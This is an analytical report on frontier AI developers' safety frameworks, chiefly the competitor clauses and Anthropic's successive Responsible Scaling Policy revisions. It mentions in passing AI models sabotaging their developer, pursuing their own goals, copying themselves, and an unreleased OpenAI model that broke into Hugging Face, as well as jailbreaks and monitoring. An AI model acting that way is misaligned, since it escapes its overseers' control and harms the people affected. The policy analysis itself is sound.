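### Clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Several developers measure the risk of their models relative to competitors' models, and Stelling and colleagues warned that this could let standards across the industry weaken over time. Competitor clauses are the most explicit provisions of this kind.

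OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. It may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. Four conditions apply:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and that the risk has changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
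4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", would now consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. This is the most the clause could allow, and the four conditions would still apply.

OpenAI could use the clause even if it had the best model in the world. If a weaker rival released a poorly protected model above the High threshold, OpenAI could lower its own safeguards for that kind of danger. But the first company to reach a threshold cannot use the clause until a rival releases such a model, so the clause will usually be more useful to a lab that is behind.

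The condition on overall risk is a test of marginal risk. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that weaker safeguards would add little danger if the two models were equally useful to criminals, but not if its own model was more capable or much more widely available.

Requiring OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival stops it from abandoning its safeguards entirely, but still lets it weaken them a lot. Suppose that one careless developer blocks 50% of dangerous requests, while three careful ones each block 99%. If a similar clause required the three only to stay above the careless developer, each could drop to 51%. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should rule out such a large drop. However, each company would assess only its own change, and three changes that look harmless separately could together add meaningful risk.

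Google DeepMind introduced its provision five months after OpenAI, in version 3.0 of its framework. According to Zhu, it allows the company to consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy a model, which the previous version did not. Zhu counted this as a weakening. The provision benefits a follower more than a leader, since a model that goes beyond everything on the market adds risk that competitors' models do not already pose.

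### From an emergency exception to an ordinary one

Anthropic had a competitor clause before either of them. A footnote in its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, in a case where AI could help stop it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would explain its case publicly as far as it could. An ordinary competitor with a better model would fall far short of this description.

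The 2024 policy contained a much broader exception. It applied if any other frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, on the grounds that the extra risk from its models would be small. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

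The two exceptions have different justifications. In 2023 Anthropic imagined that it might need powerful AI quickly to prevent a disaster. In 2024 it reasoned that its restraint would achieve little if someone else was already creating the danger. The second argument can apply whenever a competitor is careless. Unlike OpenAI's later clause, the 2024 exception did not require Anthropic to remain more careful than the rival.

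In both versions, however, Anthropic's safeguards remained mandatory unless it decided to use the exception. The commitment still applied if Anthropic was unsure how careful its rivals were.

### How Appendix A works

Anthropic reversed this arrangement in February 2026 because it had concluded that restraint by one company could not keep the overall risk low. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against the use of its models to make known biological or chemical weapons, whatever other developers do. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that every developer show that even the most powerful states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic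 itself promises only a set of measures, including ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development and published risk reports. It wrote that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

The duty to delay such AI now depends on competitors, under rules that Anthropic set out in Appendix A of the policy. They apply once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to have one. In version 3.0 this meant a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one year. What Anthropic must do then depends on who else is close:

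| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? | Until when? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes | Until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Yes | Until it reduces risk at least as well as they do |
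| At least one of these competitors cannot make such an argument | No | |
| Anthropic cannot tell how safe they are | Not unless it judges the evidence strong enough | |

Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor's safety measure that is clearly better than its own and that it could adopt at similar cost. But it does not promise to delay a model until it has done so.

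Appendix A therefore does not require a lab to delay when it is behind a careless rival. The same lab would have to delay if it were far ahead, or if all its competitors near the front were demonstrably safe.

A lab slightly ahead of a careless competitor is exempt from the duty, as a lagging lab is, because the competitor will soon have an equally capable model. Anthropic's narrow advantage in June 2026 could hardly have counted as clear evidence of a lead. Appendix A therefore loosens Anthropic's obligations in any close race with a careless competitor, whether Anthropic is ahead or behind.

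Anthropic has no duty to delay if even one competitor near the frontier cannot show that its models are safe. If there are four such competitors, and each independently has a 70% chance of being able to show this, the chance that all four can is 24%. With two competitors, it is 49%. The duty therefore becomes less likely to apply as more companies reach the frontier, even if the typical company is no less careful than before.

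The revised policy also changes what Anthropic must do when it is uncertain. The older policy required it to keep its safeguards unless it had grounds to use the exception. Under Appendix A, Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has clear or strong evidence, and companies reveal little about their unreleased models or their security. Anthropic admitted that it would often lack the information to know which situation applied and would have to use its best judgment. It would find it hardest to judge impartially when a delay was most expensive.

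In Anthropic's defence, the 2024 policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a careless competitor passed a threshold first. The change makes the most difference when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, or when they are careless but not yet dangerous. The new policy no longer requires it to hold back in those cases.

Anthropic must also follow stricter procedures if it uses a competitor's conduct to justify going ahead. If it considers the total risk from the industry's AI systems high and relies partly on marginal risk, it must publish a comparison of its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Normally, the chief executive and the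 officer responsible for the policy can approve it without them. These rules make it harder for managers to use the argument casually, but they do not set a level of total risk at which Anthropic would have to stop.

The duty of a clear leader closely resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's race model. But Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that a strict promise by a lab that is behind can also make a race safer. Anthropic gives up this possible benefit by not promising to delay when it trails a careless rival.

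### Later versions and whether anyone has used a clause

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 without changing the three situations in Appendix A. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It said this had already been true under version 3.0. The addition may reassure readers who thought the company had ruled out a unilateral pause, but it creates no new duty.

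The definition of "highly capable" changed more, which affects when Appendix A begins to apply. By version 3.4, Anthropic would declare a model highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also do so if AI progress had doubled in speed, or Anthropic expected it to, provided that automation was a plausible cause and the trend seemed likely to speed up progress further.

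Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding test, because Anthropic means two years of progress in one. If developers' computing power and methods together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve roughly 81-fold in a year to meet it. Anthropic also uses as its baseline the fastest sustained progress it had seen before AI contributed much to the work.

In July Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress far faster than it would be without them, but other sources of progress were drying up, so that the overall pace stayed the same. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to identify the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. This is coherent, but it also means that Anthropic could rely heavily on AI to do its research before Appendix A required any delay.

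None of the three companies is known to have used its competitor clause. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing alone, had "not yet arisen", and it left that statement unchanged in July. This makes it hard to argue that a rival's carelessness had already forced Anthropic to rewrite its policy. Anthropic did so because it expected that situation to arise.

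OpenAI must announce any use of its clause, and it does not appear to have announced one. When its Astra model reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that the model required stronger safeguards. The company was still applying its April 2025 framework, though it had announced two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI's reasons for the rewrite concerned its own models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company thought most of the framework dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. It had paused some of the work on Astra after finding that the model might be at the Critical threshold, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs, and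 made it compulsory for its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. It would not have chosen to do this if it cared only about speed.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, explains how the company protects models from training through to release. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, a separate document covering OpenAI's legal obligations, describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). Those voluntary practices will depend largely on whether the new version keeps the competitor clause and the requirement to remain more protective than the rival.

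## How Anthropic's scaling policy changed, and where the company stood each time

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It had the strongest released model in the industry only when it published the last one. Some of the other eight versions tightened the policy and others loosened it, so the company's rank at the time explains little by itself. Anthropic's stated reasons, its unreleased models and the timing of each change are more informative.

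### Before there was a policy

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 the company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. So even before Anthropic had a safety framework, its rivals' progress was one of its reasons for releasing a model.

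It is hard to say whether Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead in 2022. Claude was probably better than any chatbot the public could use, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and kept it private until March 2023. Both companies released their models on the same day that month, and GPT-4 was stronger.

A year later Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus beat the original GPT-4 on most of the common tests, though it acknowledged that a newer version of GPT-4 had scored higher. By June 2024 Anthropic led Epoch AI's index.

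Some critics accused the company of breaking its word. They said Amodei had told early investors that Anthropic would not advance the frontier, and one of them believed the company had promised this. Many employees disputed that Anthropic had broken any such promise. The company does not appear to have published one. Its 2023 statement described a preference and a past decision, and neither ruled out building the best model later.

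### The first policy and its rewrite

Anthropic's models were behind GPT-4 when the company published the industry's first safety framework on 19 September 2023, so in this case a lagging lab was the first to limit its own conduct.

The promise to pause was easy to keep at first, however, and became harder as Anthropic's models improved. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic described ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3, the next level, but left the higher levels largely undefined. It later explained that it had expected some of the higher levels to require measures that one company could hardly achieve alone, and had hoped that governments would recognise the danger by then and help.

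By the time of the second version, on 15 October 2024, Anthropic had been behind OpenAI for 33 days. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists several rules that the company loosened in 2024, besides lengthening the interval between evaluations:

- A model that could copy itself and keep itself running no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. It would lead to more tests and faster preparation instead.
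- Testers no longer had to use a fixed amount of computing power, such as 1%, to draw out a model's abilities, or keep a sixfold margin between the models they tested and a dangerous one.
- ASL-2 no longer required protection against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one to copy its abilities.

The same revision tightened other rules. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could significantly speed up AI development. Instead of only running tests chosen in advance, staff now had to make a positive case that a model was far from every threshold. They also had to write reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, and seek criticism from inside and outside the company. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company announced that Kaplan was taking over from Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge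 of carrying out the policy.

Anthropic said it had learned from a year of using the policy. Its own review found four shortfalls. Two were the late round of tests and the missing evaluation techniques. The company had also replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, and had not designed the tests in one area around the sixfold margin. It changed or clarified the relevant rule for three of these, and responded to the missing techniques by keeping better track of such gaps.

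This supports the explanation that Anthropic found some of its rules impractical. The rewrite was also long enough that Anthropic had probably begun it before OpenAI took the lead. But a company that resolves most of its shortfalls by relaxing the rules can end up with a policy that describes what it already does. Outsiders could not tell from the review whether better testing would have made the old rules workable.

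### A narrower security standard in May 2025

Anthropic published version 2.1 of the policy on 31 March 2025, when both Google and OpenAI had stronger released models. The new version added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research in two, a lower one for replacing an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. But Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before it had models at the current one, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels.

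Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, while OpenAI's o3 led the index. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and put ASL-3 into effect for the first time.

Anthropic justified the change by describing how a disaster would happen. At this level, it mainly feared that an unprotected model would help many people with modest skills make weapons. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, was a more likely cause than theft. It also thought few employees could steal a model. For AI research, it worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft either.

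This argument works only if insider theft is very unlikely, because a single insider who stole the model and posted it online would give those same people an unprotected copy. Anthropic did not say how unlikely it thought such a theft was.

The timing also suggests that the company wanted to avoid a delay. If it could not meet the old standard, it would have had to hold back its new model while OpenAI was ahead. But a company in the lead with a model ready for release would have had much the same incentive. The rule also appears to have been unclear. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for, and that one reading made it achievable but not very ambitious and the other made it ambitious but out of reach.

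Anthropic did not weaken the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse in the same way. It activated them because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low, though it could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic was lagging at the time, and Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many departments to work on protections against jailbreaks that the company would not otherwise have built.

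### What version 3.0 changed

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to its threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main dangers from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

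The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new version has no such sentence. These are the main differences:

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Promised if adequate safeguards are not ready | Required only in some situations that depend on competitors |
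| Security against hackers working for a state | Required for more dangerous future models | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds, with an affirmative case at the lower one | One threshold, at two years of progress in one year |
| Safeguards already in use against chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better, whatever rivals do |
| Other dangers | Radiological and nuclear weapons, with hacking under assessment | Sabotage by AI models added; the others removed |
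| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

The recommended security for the most dangerous models is roughly Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe this as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to reach that level or use its competitor clause.

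Anthropic did not explain why it removed hacking from the list. Within weeks it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skills, even though its policy no longer covered hacking.

The new reports make Anthropic more open. In them, it must describe the overall level of risk, and acknowledge a high total risk even if it thinks its own models add little. The reports also cover unreleased models that the company uses for large-scale research without human involvement, or that it thinks pose significant extra risk. But Anthropic writes the reports and decides what to remove from the public version. It has to get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

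The Roadmap is a list of public goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding. Anthropic says it will try not to lower goals just because it cannot reach them. One goal was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report weaknesses. In February the company was only moderately confident it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties that ran from April to September. This is some evidence that a company can make progress on safety without threatening to stop its own work, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

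### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, however, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Both statements can be true, because in February 2026 rivals were moving fast but no careful company had paused alone.

When Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, its released models were slightly behind OpenAI's. But it already had its unreleased Mythos-class models and, by Amodei's later account, a lead of several months, so its managers may well have thought they were ahead.

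They may not have thought so while writing it. Karnofsky considered the change urgent and wished it had gone much faster, so the work had taken some time. Anthropic's released models had trailed throughout that time, and a fear of falling behind that began in 2025 could have persisted after a better model arrived.

The content of version 3.0 is better evidence than the date. A lab trying to catch up would probably drop whatever was slowing its next release. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including ASL-3, which sometimes annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests. It removed promises about models it had not yet built. Removing them would do little to close a gap in February 2026, but it would protect the company from having to stop later.

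According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no realistic way to protect models against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or limiting deployment so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic also cited RAND's judgment that the next security level, SL5, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

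The old policy required Anthropic to wait if its safeguards were not ready. That rule was impossible to follow only if the company also intended to keep developing at full speed. Karnofsky did not think a long pause would be good for Anthropic or the world, partly because some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity. The argument that the rule was impractical therefore depends partly on competition.

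Another part of the argument is that the threat of a pause discouraged staff from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky said this had distorted the company's risk assessments. The decision about Opus 4.6 was close enough that such pressure could have mattered, though nobody has shown that it changed the result. The pressure would have been much weaker if pausing had not meant losing ground to rivals.

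The problem of ambiguous evidence depends less on competitors. Anthropic had expected to have a clear warning to show governments and other companies when a model crossed a threshold. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, but the results didn't prove that the models could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. A unilateral pause based on this evidence would probably have persuaded few people.

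Anthropic also blamed the political climate, which had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. That shift can explain why the company stopped expecting a law to bind its rivals, but not why it acted in February 2026, because Karnofsky said the company had not recently discovered that strong regulation was unlikely. One critic objected that the European Union's Code of Practice already tells developers to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. This rule is closer to the old promise than Anthropic's account of the political climate suggests, although the developer judges the risks there too.

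Version 3.0 looks more like an attempt by a lab at or near the front to avoid falling behind than a laggard's attempt to catch up. Competition was a major cause, along with rules that had proved hard to apply. There is little sign that OpenAI's narrow lead that month caused the change.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Much of the anger about version 3.0 came from people who said employees had assured them the policy was binding. One critic reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. When some of these conversations turned to whether Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier, employees replied that any such promise was vague, but that the policy was an explicit commitment outsiders should hold the company to. Another critic said people had made career decisions because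 of the promise to pause.

These are later recollections of private conversations, and they show at most what some employees believed or wanted others to believe. Anthropic had always said publicly that it would revise the policy, and had set out how. The policy had also included a competitor clause since 2023, though at first only for an extreme emergency. Anthropic was therefore using a power it had reserved when it replaced the text.

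Critics answered that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever a pause becomes inconvenient. They had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, not to drop the rule that it would stop development if safeguards were missing.

Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. He had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and said the main goals were to get companies working on safeguards, try out rules that might become law and build agreement about the risks, not to bring about a voluntary pause. METR's original proposal had allowed for escape clauses, and Karnofsky had later suggested one for cases in which a less careful developer was close to building a more capable model. But he wished that Anthropic's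 first policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

In his reply, he explains his own views better than he defends the company. Anthropic's published text up to May 2025 described a commitment not to train or deploy, and readers could take it seriously without private assurances. Williams and Freund think many people took it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The fairest description is that Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the policy but withdrew a promise it had encouraged people to rely on.

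Williams and Freund were at first mainly concerned that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that released a model without the promised safeguards would have faced an outcry, and a pause would have convincingly shown that it thought the danger was real. A report in which the company admits a high risk and justifies going ahead would have less effect. They also thought that Anthropic could have made other unconditional promises with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability level.

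They later became more positive about the rewrite, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought the company could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it on paper but use the competitor clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred honesty about the company's limits to a promise it would not keep, and thought the Roadmap and Risk Reports made up for some of the loss.

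Keeping the promise until Anthropic had to use the clause would have had an advantage they do not discuss. The company would have had to announce, at a particular moment and about a particular model, that it was going ahead without the safeguards it considered necessary. Karnofsky preferred an earlier change, but he did not think waiting was obviously wrong. He said the old rules were already distorting which safety work the company chose to do.

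Zvi's broader criticism doesn't depend on whether Anthropic broke a promise. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests. But he considers even its best practices far from adequate for superintelligence, and thinks that persuading rivals to copy them is too small a benefit to justify helping to speed up the race. If he is right, the old policy would also have been inadequate, unless Anthropic had been willing to pause under it.

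### From version 3.1 to the November 2026 filing

Anthropic made four smaller revisions after February. By released models, it was behind for three of them and narrowly ahead for the last:

| Version | Position | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Behind OpenAI | For faster progress to count, automation must be a plausible cause | Models that could replace all research staff also meet the AI research threshold |
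| 3.2, 29 April | Behind OpenAI | Nothing significant | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews, approves the reviewers and must get regular briefings |
| 3.3, 26 May | Behind OpenAI | For new biological and chemical weapons, a model must replace a rare specialist, not just give significant help | Harm comparable to COVID-19 is enough, instead of harm far beyond it |
| 3.4, 8 July | Narrowly ahead | A harder test for AI research; fewer staff see complete Risk Reports, which may cover the situation up to 30 days earlier | Anthropic must say in general terms when it has removed material from a public report |

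Anthropic's revisions to the policy did not get looser as it fell further behind. The clearest tightening, version 3.2, came while the company was behind, and version 3.4, which mostly loosened the policy, came when it was ahead.

The most important change in version 3.4 is to the threshold for AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the threshold at progress twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, on a trend that "could lead" to further acceleration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration must now seem likely, not just possible. Anthropic said that the threshold had proved difficult to define.

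A week after this revision took effect, Anthropic may have been at the threshold, which is a speed-up in progress by a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the private version of Anthropic's August report implied a speed-up of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

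This was the third time Anthropic had changed a rule shortly before it might have had to apply it. The company narrowed its security standard eight days before putting it into effect, and removed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher two weeks after saying it was hard to rule out. These changes fit better with how soon a rule might take effect than with Anthropic's rank, since the company was behind in May 2025, close to the front in February 2026 and narrowly ahead in July. One explanation is that promises become harder to keep when keeping them means giving something up. Another is that people find the flaws in a rule when they first try to use it. Both are probably true to some extent.

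In November METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold.

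Anthropic then declared, in a 10 November filing for its planned share listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the policy covers expected acceleration as well as acceleration that has already happened. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind and its redactions prevented METR from publishing some of the forecasts.

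The declaration gives some support to Karnofsky's argument that the company would be more candid once reaching a threshold no longer meant it might have to stop work. However, companies that sell shares can be liable for leaving important facts out of their filings, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Fear of a lawsuit may have prompted the disclosure as much as the redesigned policy did. The original filing had warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and two weeks later, on 2 November, the company added that this had already occurred.

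Meeting the threshold triggers the commitments about competitors, but OpenAI's best model was about level with Anthropic's, so Anthropic could not claim the clear lead that would most directly oblige it to delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that the company had nonetheless postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the capabilities of the next one, much less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer. Anthropic took both steps while it was at or near the top of the index, so they do not show whether it would do the same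 if it were behind.

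## Faster releases and wider deployment at Google and OpenAI

Labs sometimes loosen their precautions without changing their safety frameworks. The loosening is then visible only in earlier releases, shorter testing, wider access and late safety reports. Google and OpenAI have each lost ground to a rival on a known date, so their next steps are fairly easy to trace. Changes in their precautions are harder to trace because neither company publishes a full record of its testing.

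### Google after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, Google was widely considered the world leader in AI research (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). Google had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021, but by late 2022 it had let only small groups try it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that people would not have accepted the company's chatbot then because "it still had a lot of issues". His explanation sounds like concern for Google's reputation as much as for safety.

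OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About three weeks later, the New York Times reported that Google saw such tools as a "code red" threat to its search engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022). 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT* added that Pichai had moved teams from across the company to AI products, with a May conference as the target.

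In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation on how Google would speed up. According to the extracts in *NYT: Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*, Google had set up a fast-track review, the "Green Lane", to push the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. Google would also look for ways to let development teams carry out their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI. It announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

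Google planned to accept more risk within two months of losing its position, which is unusually direct evidence of the pressure on a company that falls behind. But Google had fallen behind in products and public attention, and it is unclear whether LaMDA was less capable than the model behind ChatGPT. The threat was to Google's search business.

Google may also have learned that a flawed chatbot was less of a risk to a company's reputation than it had assumed, since millions of people used ChatGPT despite its mistakes. Pichai said Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway, so the code red may not have changed the date by much. OpenAI had itself hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. At Meta, which was also behind, employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products, according to a news report reposted by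 Kowatek.

Nobody has published how long Google's reviews took before and after the Green Lane, so how much Google loosened them is unknown. Google had no safety framework to violate at the time; it released its first in May 2024, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone for free, without a model card, a developer's description of a model's tests and limitations. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) listed three sets of promises that this appeared to break. In the first, made at the White House in 2023, Google agreed to publish a report for every major public model more powerful than the best existing one. That promise almost certainly applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google was advertising it as the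 best model available.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a campaign group that wants to halt frontier AI development, records what happened next. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was "experimental". Google published a card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when it moved the model from "experimental" to "preview". The card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a mention of "third party external testers" but did not name them.

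Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was six pages long, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the model was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. A longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In April, Google had not answered reporters' questions about government testing.

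Google says it tested the model before release, and nobody has shown otherwise. It therefore loosened its disclosure rather than its testing, but the report came three weeks late, so outsiders who might have objected to the release could not use it in time.

Google had the best model as soon as it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was behind OpenAI while it prepared the release. Any company that takes first place with a new model makes its release decisions from a lower place, at least as measured by released models. So Google may have skipped the model card in a hurry to get ahead, even though it ranked first on the day of the release.

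Other companies' behaviour counts against this explanation. OpenAI led for most of early 2025, yet it published the safety report for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing it. In April it released GPT-4.1 with no safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Meta, which was behind, published a short card for Llama 4 that drew similar complaints. The Trump administration had also cancelled Biden's executive order on AI and wanted lighter regulation, so breaking a promise made to his White House was less likely to have consequences.

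Google has since done better, though not consistently. It published a safety framework report when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and held back a more powerful mode called Deep Think for further safety testing, according to The Stack's *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform*. In December Google DeepMind (2025) named some of its outside testers, including Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. In early 2026, however, Google released an upgraded Deep Think without any safety results. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company said that the upgrade did not trigger any requirements under its framework, but that it had done extra tests and would share them soon.

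Google was behind OpenAI while preparing all three releases but published a safety report on time for only one. Of the other two models, it treated one as "experimental" and the other as an upgrade too small to count, much as OpenAI treated GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model". A company that decides which releases its promises cover can release a model sooner without formally breaking those promises.

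### One week to test GPT-4o

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, the first major model it tested under its Preparedness Framework. Three people told the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one said. They said that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

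OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that it was "not the best way to do it". He described several preparations:

- The team held practice runs in the weeks before launch and had human evaluators standing by in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
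- If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
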